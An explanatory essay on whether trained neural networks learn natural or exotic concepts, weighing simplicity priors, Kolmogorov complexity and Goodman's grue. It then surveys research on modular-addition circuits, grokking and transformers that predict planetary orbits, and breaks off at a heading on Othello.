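# Natural and exotic mechanisms: simplicity arguments about which concepts a trained AI learns

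## The argument from simplicity to natural concepts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by starting from random values and changing them a little at a time until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The network's *mechanism* is the internal procedure it ends up using to turn inputs into outputs. Engineers can check the outputs much more easily than the mechanism, and two networks that agree on every training example may have very different mechanisms.

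This matters in practice when a network receives a new kind of input. Suppose a company trains a network to pick out photographs of diamonds, and it stops making mistakes. The network may have formed something like the concept "diamond", or it may respond to a mixture of reflections, backgrounds and camera settings that happened to accompany diamonds in every training photograph. A *natural* mechanism works through a concept that is short to describe and that many different learners would find. An *exotic* mechanism gives the same outputs in training without using that concept. These terms have no standard definitions. Other writers speak of "alien", "unnatural" or "weird" concepts, and "natural" is used for at least three different ideas.

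Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, think simplicity makes natural mechanisms more likely than exotic ones. They argue that training tends to find simple solutions, and that the simple solution is the one that contains the natural concept.

### What training data leave open

Even for a very small network, many functions can fit the same training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that read seven binary digits and answer 0 or 1. A function here is a complete table of answers, one for each of the 128 possible inputs. If the training set contains 64 of those inputs, the answers to the other 64 can be anything, so 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit the training set perfectly. Nearly all of them do no better than guessing on the other 64 inputs. A training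 method's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it produce some of these functions rather than others, and a trained network's *generalisation* is how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

We could not tell from even the full table which mechanism produced it. A child who has memorised the times tables and a child who knows how to multiply give the same answers up to twelve times twelve, so someone who only marks their tests could not tell which was which.

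### The argument and the reply

Call a mechanism *sufficient* if it does as well on the training data as its rivals, whatever it does elsewhere. The argument then goes:

1. Training favours simple mechanisms.
2. The simplest sufficient mechanism uses concept C.
3. So the trained model learns C.

C might be "diamond" or "what this person wants". The case for step 2 is that a good concept saves a lot of space. A diamond detector without the concept would need a separate rule for each cut, setting and kind of lighting, and those rules would soon take up more space than the concept.

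Step 3 is ambiguous, because a model may represent C without C having much effect on how it acts. A con artist, for example, understands very well what his victim wants without trying to provide it. An argument that a model will *form* a concept therefore doesn't show that training will make the model *use* it.

An early version of the argument started from human psychology. In *Concept Safety* (2015), Kaj Sotala proposed that any learning task and its data may have one best way of sorting the data, which learners fall into without anyone building it in. Humans and AIs might then arrive at similar concepts by different routes. One piece of evidence was word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language system learns for each word. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody programmed in a notion of gender. Sotala acknowledged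 a weakness in this evidence, which is that the systems picked up human categories because they had learned from human sentences. A companion paper argued that the human brain seems to generate its concepts with a fairly limited set of rules, and that an AI with similar rules could learn similar concepts, according to the abstract in *New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Sotala was a research associate. The abstract also lists possible obstacles: human thought depends on having a body, carries leftovers from evolution and gets many of its concepts from social life.

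A commenter on Sotala's post, jacob_cannell, argued for the stronger conclusion that, given a dataset, a goal and a set of constraints, "there naturally can only ever be a single optimal solution", apart from different encodings of it. Real learners never reach the optimum, but jacob_cannell thought the range of possible solutions narrows to one as they approach it. Sotala replied that two more assumptions are needed to conclude that humans and AIs would share concepts. The first is that the same organisation of data is best for both living cells and digital computers, which Sotala thought probably false if taken literally. The second is that evolution brought the brain close to that optimum, which is plausible for combining sight and touch but much less so for abstract mathematics.

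Critics of the simplicity argument usually reply by describing an exotic mechanism, a procedure that fits all the training data without using C. One example is enough to refute the claim that the model *must* learn C. But most defenders need only the claim that the model will *probably* learn C, and showing that an exotic mechanism exists does very little to weaken that, just as the existence of a bizarre theory on which the sun fails to rise tomorrow gives us little reason to doubt that it will rise. To challenge the weaker claim, the critic has to show that exotic mechanisms are about as simple as the natural one, that there are a great many of them, or that training does not favour simplicity in the relevant sense.

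### Weighing one mechanism against many

The first two of these can be quantified. A *simplicity prior* is a rule that gives simpler hypotheses more weight before anyone looks at the data. In the best-known version, a program L bits long gets weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains the rule roughly as the chance of producing an output by feeding random bits to a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The chance that L coin flips spell out one particular program of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ.

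Suppose a natural mechanism needs 100 bits and its exotic rivals need 110 bits each. If all of them fit the training data perfectly, their relative probabilities depend only on their prior weights.

| Mechanisms | Bits each | Number | Total weight | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 1 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | – |
| Exotic, a single rival | 110 | 1 | 2⁻¹¹⁰ | 1,024 to 1 for the natural mechanism |
| Exotic, a crowd of rivals | 110 | 4,096 | 2⁻⁹⁸ | 4 to 1 for the exotic mechanisms |

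A rival that is ten bits longer than the natural mechanism is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less likely. The bottom row has 4,096 such rivals, so together they are four times as likely as the natural mechanism. The natural mechanism is still the most likely single candidate, but its probability is only one in five. In general, rivals that are k bits longer are together more likely than the natural mechanism once there are more than 2ᵏ of them.

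So even if a defender shows that C gives the simplest mechanism, that mechanism may still be improbable. But natural mechanisms also come in variants, and a fair count includes those. Neth points out that this kind of prior adds up the weights of all the minimal programs that give the same output, so an output is more probable when more of these programs produce it. If there are 4,096 ways of writing the natural mechanism in 100 bits, the odds go back to 1,024 to 1 in its favour. It also matters whether the exotic rivals behave in many different ways on new inputs, or whether most of them agree with the natural mechanism nearly everywhere. The dispute over counting arguments, which infer that an outcome is unlikely because few of the sufficient solutions produce it, is largely about how to do this count.

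### Bits in which language?

The numbers 100 and 110 in the table were assumed. The usual definition behind such numbers is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give some examples in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. A string of ten thousand 1s is simple because a short program can print "1" ten thousand times. The digits of π look random but are also simple, because a short program computes them. Most strings have no such short program. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be compressed by more than ten bits.

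Programs come in different languages, though, and an object with a short program in one may need a long program in another. The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant C (a number here, nothing to do with the concept C) such that, for every string x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

where K₁ and K₂ are the complexities in the two languages. The proof takes a few lines. Somebody can write a compiler in LISP that translates Java programs. Put the compiler in front of the shortest Java program for x, and the result is a LISP program for x. It is longer than the Java program by the length of the compiler, and that length does not depend on x. The same works in the other direction.

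For very long objects a fixed constant hardly matters. For a single comparison it can matter more than anything else. Grünwald and Vitányi draw this conclusion themselves: the theory is about how complexity grows, and a statement that one particular object has one particular complexity "is not very meaningful". A gap of ten bits between a natural mechanism and an exotic one is smaller than any realistic compiler, so a change of language can reverse it. (No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, either. In practice people run a compression program and measure the result.)

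The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same problem in 1955. He called a thing *grue* if it is examined before some future date t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds first examined after t. Green seems simpler because the definition of grue mentions a date, but that depends on which words are basic. If people's basic words were "grue" and "bleen", where bleen means "blue if examined before t, and otherwise green", they would have to mention the date to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

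Neth carries this over to programs. After a long run of zeros, we would like a simplicity prior to predict another zero. It does so on what Neth calls a "natural" universal machine, because "print 0 forever" is shorter there than "print ten zeros, then 1s". The second program is shorter on a "gruesome" machine, which has different basic operations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) grants that once simplicity means shortest description, the remaining subjectivity is in the choice of description language.

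The standard answer is that people who start with different languages will agree in the end if they see enough data. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes a similar point about vocabulary and calls grue a "small-n effect", one that fades as the learning problems grow. Someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" once and use the definition from then on. That seems right, and it helps the defender of natural concepts a bit, since a large model that uses a concept in a thousand places needs to define it only once. But it leaves open what a learner does with limited data. Neth adds that the guarantee of agreement holds for the ideal prior, which no computer can calculate, and that the approximations computers can calculate do not always converge.

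Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) note in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that description length depends on the learning algorithm, because the algorithm may have knowledge of the task built into its basic operations. Step 2 of the argument is therefore a claim about what has a short description in the trained network's own language. The fact that "diamond" is one short word in English is at best a hint about that.

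### Three senses of "natural"

So far "natural" has meant *short to describe*. People who use the simplicity argument often shift to two other meanings. One is *shared across learners*, meaning that many different minds or networks would learn the concept from the same data. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that most high-level concepts are shared in this way. The other is *familiar to humans*, meaning that people already have the concept and probably a word for it.

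Simplicity and familiarity to humans don't always go together. An example from the discussion under Sotala's post is the Gabor filter, a small striped patch that responds to edges at a certain angle. The first stage of visual processing in the brain breaks an image down into these filters, and most layered machine vision systems learn much the same ones from natural images. One short formula describes them and very different learners find them, but hardly anyone outside vision science has heard of them. "Betrayal" is the reverse case, because every human adult knows what it is, but nobody has written a short definition that gets the cases right.

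Philosophers have a parallel dispute. On the traditional view, a natural property marks a real division in the world, whatever anyone thinks. The metaphysician David Lewis held this view and rejected the idea that human psychology could make some properties more natural than others. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors gives the mind a larger role. In his theory a concept is a region in a space of perceived qualities such as hue and brightness, and a natural concept is a *convex* region, meaning that if two points belong to it, so does everything between them. Green meets this condition, but grue doesn't because its region breaks in two at time t. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, object that this condition measures only how economical a concept is for a particular kind of mind, and they would rather call it "cognitive sparseness". They also discuss Gärdenfors's own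 worry that a person could pick a space in which their favourite property comes out natural, which is the same problem that arises with the choice of programming language.

In AI safety, people usually care about the familiar sense, since they want the model to have *their* concept of harm or honesty. The simplicity argument supports at most the short sense. Concluding that the model's concepts are also familiar requires something more, such as Sotala's two assumptions or training on human language.

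### Measures other than program length

Program length also leaves out properties that matter for a network, such as *run time*, the number of steps a mechanism takes. A program that tries every possible set of physical laws in turn is short but far too slow to be practical. Looking up an answer in a giant table is quick, even though the table makes the program long. An ordinary network has a fixed number of layers and so a fixed number of steps per pass, and the shortest program for a task may need more steps than that.

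Another measure is the *weight norm*, the overall size of the weights, usually calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. On this measure, a mechanism is simpler if it produces the same outputs with smaller weights. Many training methods penalise large weights, but this penalty cannot fully explain why networks generalise. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which networks generalised well without it.

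Their own measure, the *share of weight space*, is the fraction of weight settings for which the network computes a given function f. This fraction, P(f), is also the probability that randomly chosen weights yield f. The measure needs no programming language because the network's design serves that purpose. It also bears directly on training, because an algorithm that moves around weight space is more likely to end up in a large region than in a tiny one.

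These measures can rank the same two mechanisms differently. An argument that training will avoid an exotic mechanism because it takes more bits to describe needs some reason to think that training favors shorter descriptions.

### Do networks favour simple functions?

For input-output functions, there is decent evidence that they do. Valle Pérez and colleagues took a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, drew up to ten billion random settings of its weights, and counted which functions came out. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions on seven binary digits, about 3 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, no function would ever have turned up twice. In fact a few turned up constantly. The researchers estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, and all the common functions were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten their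 tables of answers a lot. The pattern fitted a bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2⁻ᵃᴷ⁺ᵇ

where K is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. The likelihood of a function falls exponentially as its complexity rises, much as in the 2⁻ᴸ prior. A larger network with random weights, sorting a thousand photographs, showed a similar link between probability and simplicity.

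The researchers in that experiment could not weaken the networks' bias towards simple functions, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for how well they generalised. Mingard and colleagues, a team that included two of the same researchers, weakened the bias by using networks with tanh units and widening the spread of their starting weights. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the rest. On simple targets, the strongly biased networks did much better. They also tended to learn functions simpler than the target, while the weakly biased ones tended to learn functions more complex than it. On very complex targets, both did badly.

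As with the 4,096 rivals, the result depends on how many functions there are at each level of complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each one shrinks like 2⁻ᴷ. These effects cancel, so simple and complex functions get about the same total weight, and the training data can determine which kind the network learns. In the weakly biased network, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions outnumber simple ones by even more, so the network keeps learning complex ones. A bias towards simplicity is therefore not enough for the simple solution to win unless probability falls fast enough with complexity to offset the growing number of functions.

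These results come from random weights, but real training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of the same work, Mingard, Rees and colleagues multiplied the random-weight probabilities by how well functions of each complexity fit the data. This predicted quite well the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found. They saw the same general pattern with photographs and handwritten digits, but those networks were too big for the full calculation. They also say that simplicity is probably one of many biases that networks have, and think that much of the success of models like GPT-4 comes from the other biases.

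These experiments measure the complexity of a function's table of answers, which is 128 digits long, so two mechanisms that produce the same table get the same score. If a natural and an exotic mechanism would disagree on new inputs, they compute different functions, and the evidence gives some reason to expect the simpler function. But if they agree on every input and differ only internally, the evidence doesn't favor either one. It also isn't direct evidence about concepts, because nobody looked for them in these experiments.

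### Amount of data and choice of optimiser

Two papers from 2026 make the first two steps of the argument more conditional. Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression. To send someone a list of labels, one can first send a model that predicts them and then send corrections wherever the model falls short. With N training examples, the expected cost is

L + N × D

where L is the length of the model in bits and D is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. A learner that keeps this total as low as possible will put up with a crude model when N is small, and pay for a better one when N is large.

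They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was above or below five. Each image held three clues: a colour that was easy to learn but unreliable, the shape of the digit, which determined the label, and a watermark from a bank of random patterns, which was very informative but took a lot of memorising. To illustrate the theory with invented figures, suppose the colour model takes 50 bits plus 0.3 bits per label, the shape model 250 bits plus 0.1 per label, and the watermark model 2,250 bits with nothing extra per label. Colour then takes the fewest bits in total up to 1,000 examples, shape from there to 20,000, and the watermark after that. The real networks moved between clues as the theory predicted.

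This is awkward for step 2, which relies on the task alone to determine the simplest sufficient mechanism. Which mechanisms are sufficient also depends on the amount of data. With too little, the learner takes a shortcut, and with a great deal it may learn a more intricate concept than the intended one because it predicts slightly better. The shortcut can itself be a natural concept. A common example in this research is a classifier that is meant to tell water birds from land birds but learns to look for water, a familiar concept that is short to describe, in the background.

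The problem for step 1 is the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a faster method that the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 adopted. In simple networks, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, so its solution starts simple and grows more complex in stages. Muon evens out the size of each update across all directions, and a simplified version of it learns all the patterns at once, without those stages.

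This does not always make things worse. In one test, the researchers added a bright pixel to images of digits, and the pixel's position revealed the correct answer. Networks trained with Muon relied more on the pixel than those trained with gradient descent, which relied more on the digit. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon did better, because the pixel was now the strongest pattern and gradient descent learned it first.

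Another of their experiments comes close to a direct test of a natural mechanism against an exotic one. A network had to map the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed answers. There were seven input formats and seven output channels, all connected through one shared middle layer, and training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. The compact solution is to identify the number, whatever its format, and pass that on. The alternative is to memorise each combination separately. Gradient descent and simplified Muon both eliminated the training error. The network trained with gradient descent also got the 35 unseen combinations right, and its middle layer had shrunk to about four dimensions, as many as there were numbers. The network trained with simplified Muon had memorised the combinations it saw and did badly on the others.

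## Small networks that learn modular addition and planetary orbits

Eight hours after six o'clock it is two o'clock, so on a clock face 8 + 6 = 2. Mathematicians call this addition *modulo* 12, which means adding the numbers, dividing by 12 and keeping the remainder. Like the networks that mapped the numbers 1 to 4 in different formats, a network that learns such sums can memorise each combination or find a rule that covers all of them. Researchers have analysed the inner workings of several of these networks and can describe the rule fairly exactly. Planetary orbits also follow a short rule, Newton's law of gravitation, but a network that predicts orbits almost perfectly does not seem to have learned it.

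### The clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on addition modulo a prime number. With a modulus of 113, for example, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The researchers gave the networks some of the sums with their answers, but not the rule. A transformer turns each item in a sequence, called a *token*, into an embedding (a list of numbers), and a step called *attention* then combines information from different tokens.

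A network could pass this training by storing a table of answers. A complete table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 possible answers, which takes just under 7 bits, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. A programmer could write the rule for modular addition in one line, but only because programming languages have a built-in operation for remainders. Networks don't, so the rule might have been long when written in terms of the operations they do have.

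It turned out to be fairly short. The network had placed the numbers on circles and was adding them as angles. For a modulus p, it works like this:

1. Turn a into the angle A = 2πka/p, and b into B = 2πkb/p, and store the cosine and sine of each. The whole number k is the *frequency*. With k = 1 the numbers go round the circle once, with k = 2 they go round twice, and so on.
2. Find the combined angle from the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
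3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), add up the scores from all the frequencies in use, and pick the c with the highest total.

At the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every cosine equals 1, its largest possible value.

For 8 + 6 modulo 12 with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so A is 240° and B is 180°. Then cos A = −0.5, sin A = −0.87, cos B = −1 and sin B = 0. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the combined angle, which is therefore 60°, or two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, opposite 2 on the clock, scores −1.

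One circle is enough in principle, but the margin becomes tiny when the modulus is large. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. Adding a second circle with k = 40, which puts the numbers in a different order, raises the margin over the highest-scoring wrong answer to about 0.09. The trained networks used between three and eight frequencies.

### The late switch from memorising

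The network learned this algorithm later in training. At first, its accuracy on the training sums quickly reached 100%, while its accuracy on other sums stayed low. After a long plateau, its accuracy on the other sums also rose sharply, a late jump that researchers call *grokking*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes it as a move "from rote memorization to principled understanding".

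Nanda and colleagues found that the network changes gradually on the inside, even though the jump looks sudden from outside. They deleted everything from the network except its key frequencies and measured the error, which shows how well the trigonometry works on its own. They also measured the error after deleting only the key frequencies. Both measures changed steadily well before the jump. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists the phases as memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, where a *circuit* is a part of the network that does one recognisable job. The jump happens during cleanup. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network already has the general algorithm by then, but noise from the memorised answers is spoiling its output.

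*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports an explanation from Varma and colleagues of why training discards a table that makes no mistakes on the training examples. These networks were trained with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. In their account, a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and the penalty favours whichever can produce the right answers with smaller weights. The table needs larger weights with each further training example, whereas the trigonometric circuit needs weights of about the same size for any number of examples. This explanation predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if its training continued on a small enough dataset, and experiments confirmed the prediction.

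The first two steps of the simplicity argument both hold in this case, where simplicity specifically means small weights. The result also depends on having enough examples, as we would expect from the compression account of learning.

Training may not find a short solution even when one exists. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, both make this point about modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes a partial explanation of how training finds the solution, a kind of lottery in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a head start and training strengthens those.

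### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the clock algorithm and found that very similar networks often seemed to use a different method, which they called the pizza.

The pizza also starts with numbers on a circle. But where the clock multiplies cosines and sines together to add the angles, the pizza takes the midpoint of the two points:

½(cos A + cos B, sin A + sin B) = cos((A − B)/2) × (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2))

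The last bracket is a direction with angle (A + B)/2. The factor in front of it sets the midpoint's distance from the centre, and a negative factor puts the midpoint on the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. These lines cut the disc like a pizza, and the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on.

For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the points are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). Their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at 210°, on the line through 1 and 7. The midpoints for 12 + 2, 11 + 3 and 9 + 5 are on that line too, so the line stands for the answer 2.

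The method breaks down for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Ten plus four is also 2, but the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, which is also the midpoint of every other opposite pair. With an odd modulus such as 113, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and their midpoints are hard to tell apart. The network gets round this by also learning another circle, on which numbers that were opposite on the first one are close together. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue, describes this solution during an argument over whether an AI could learn to be nice.

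The method a network used seemed to depend on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the width of the network and the strength of its attention, and found sharp switches between the clock and pizza methods. The pizza method averages two points, which needs no multiplication, so it suits a network whose attention gives every token equal weight. They also found that some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel.

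They told the two apart by the score each network gives the right answer. This score should depend on the distance between the inputs in a pizza but not in a clock, because a pizza uses the inputs' midpoint, which moves towards the centre as the distance grows. They measured how little the score depends on distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, with high values for clocks. The value was 0.85 for one of their clock networks and 0.17 for one of their pizza networks.

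### One algorithm or two

If two nearly identical networks can learn different algorithms for modular addition from the same data, that counts against the idea that learners converge on shared concepts, even on a task this simple. Work from 2025 suggests that the algorithms differ less than they first appeared to.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The argument starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits one large remainder problem into several small ones. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 has remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the possibilities to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second narrows them to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other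 number is in both lists.

The theorem requires a modulus that splits into factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13, but 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues found that networks still do something similar, using approximate groups instead of exact ones. Each frequency corresponds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is the only one in all the groups. When they replaced the activity of individual neurons with fitted sine waves in networks with one to four layers, accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings.

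They also proved how many circles are enough. Let n be the modulus, and choose m frequencies at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm as long as

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for n = 113, which fits the three to eight that Nanda and colleagues saw. For a modulus of a million, 13 are enough, while the table would have a trillion entries. (The network does still have to store a position on each circle for every number.)

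A network with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learns every possible frequency, of which there are 56 when n = 113. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either another layer or trainable embeddings reduces this to a handful, and they say they don't know why.

An abstract description can make two mechanisms look alike by leaving out what distinguishes them. McCracken and colleagues compare clock and pizza to two implementations of one search procedure, which can compile to quite different machine code. In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the trained clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They looked at groups of neurons with the same frequency, at the stage where the two methods should differ. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99%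 of the variation, and the points formed the same filled disc, which is the pizza pattern. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

They did find one real variation, in networks that receive their two inputs through separate weights. There the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and the disc is a flattened version of it. This may explain why networks of that type in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), trained with several different learning rules, all scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on Zhong's measure, higher than the original clock.

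So different networks seem to converge on sine waves of a few frequencies, with some variation in how they combine them. That makes the mechanism natural in two of the senses introduced earlier, since it is short and shared across learners. It is much less familiar to humans, who can read a clock but don't add whole numbers by finding the midpoint of two points on several circles at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that humans can always understand the algorithms networks use to generalise. Modular addition fits the conjecture, although mathematically trained people took several years to agree on what the algorithm was.

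### A network that predicts orbits

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also covers many other motions: two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with the force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained only to predict positions would get as far as Newton.

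They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and wrote each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. It predicted very well, including on solar systems it had never seen. Its error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a hundred steps.

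They then *fine-tuned* the network to predict forces, meaning that they continued its training on a small new dataset. This dataset gave the true force at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system, and the network's predictions for the other points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran *symbolic regression*, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

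A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities did well on the same data, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. So the examples were enough to recover the law when the learner already had the right variables.

### The test of inductive bias

A network could fail on a single quantity such as force for some incidental reason, so Vafa and colleagues designed a broader test, the *inductive bias probe*. The test is based on a system's *state*, the facts that determine what happens next. For a planet, these are the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should use the state when it generalises from a few examples to new cases.

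For orbits, the researchers made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. The answers in each dataset were a different simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on each dataset and recorded its predictions on other orbits. Many functions fit 100 examples, so no single prediction can be marked right or wrong, and the test instead uses the pattern across all 100 copies. If the network relies on the state, each copy should give nearly the same answer for two orbits in nearly the same state, and often different answers for two orbits in very different states.

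The orbit network failed on both counts, often giving similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had pieced together rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, that work for some parts of the data.

The probe can give a positive result, as the team found when it trained networks on a token that moves left or right along a line of a few squares. The state in this task is just the token's position. The networks did well with two squares, but their scores fell as the number of squares rose to five. *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, an MIT news article about the research, reports that the ability "faded fast" as the examples became more complex.

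### Objections and replies

In the main simulations, a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so the network can't infer the mass from the planet's positions. The force on the planet is proportional to its mass, so testing the network on force could be unfair. Vafa and colleagues largely dealt with this problem. For our solar system, they removed the masses by rescaling the forces on each orbit so that the largest was 1. In the larger test, they gave the network two true values from every test orbit, so only the distance varied. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do depend on both masses. The resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

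The Algorithmic Bridge's commentary *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to the name "foundation model", which usually refers to very large models with broad training. The objection seems fair, and it limits how much we can learn about such models from the result. Vafa and colleagues did run a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the full orbits and 2% of the forces, and had to fill in the rest without being told that they were forces. Most of the results were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are well behind the current ones.

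In the most informative reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) worked out what the network released by Vafa's team had learned instead. They found a problem with the bins. The network starts with a random embedding for each of the 7,000 bins on an axis, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It had learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of a bin's position from its embedding had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network cannot compute r, which it needs to compute the force.

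Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on plain coordinates without bins. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. These networks predicted orbits better than the ones with bins, but they still did not arrive at Newton when they could see the last 100 positions. They did when they could see only the last two:

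| Positions the network can see | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the past and continue it, as Kepler would have done. With two, it has too little information to fit an ellipse, and it computes something very close to the gravitational force. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step Δt,

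next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now.

The ellipse also makes better predictions when the inputs are noisy. If each coordinate has a random error of size σ, the first two terms of this formula, which use only the last two positions, already have an error of √5 σ, while an ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages most of the noise away. Gravity shifts a planet at distance 1 by only 0.04 per step, less than the noise of 0.1 that worked best in these experiments.

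In the networks of Liu and colleagues, the mechanism learned instead of Newton's was Kepler's, which is also short to describe and has been familiar to humans for four hundred years. This matters for the simplicity argument because critics could take Vafa's result as a case of a network learning an exotic mechanism, a mess of heuristics, instead of a natural one. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu points out that people catch balls without solving Newton's equations and concludes that "world models are not unique".

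But it doesn't follow that Vafa's network had learned a good Keplerian model. Its map of positions was poor, and a network with an accurate ellipse and an accurate map should predict the rescaled forces easily, since they depend only on distance. The two teams also measured different things. Liu and colleagues used *linear probes*, which check whether a weighted sum of a network's internal activity can recover a quantity. A probe can find a quantity that the network never uses. Vafa's tests check whether the network uses what it has learned when the task changes, which is much closer to what people want from a model of the world.

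Other systems can also do a task without accurately modelling the world behind it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied three AI systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pole balanced on a cart, and that use an internal model to predict what their actions will do. None of the systems solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. One could swing up the pole using camera images, although its internal predictions were nearly worthless. When the researchers removed the parts that had learned directly from reward and planned with the internal model alone, performance collapsed. Versions that received exact positions and velocities instead of images had much better internal models, so the form of the input made a large difference here too.

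### Othello: a board or a bag of rules

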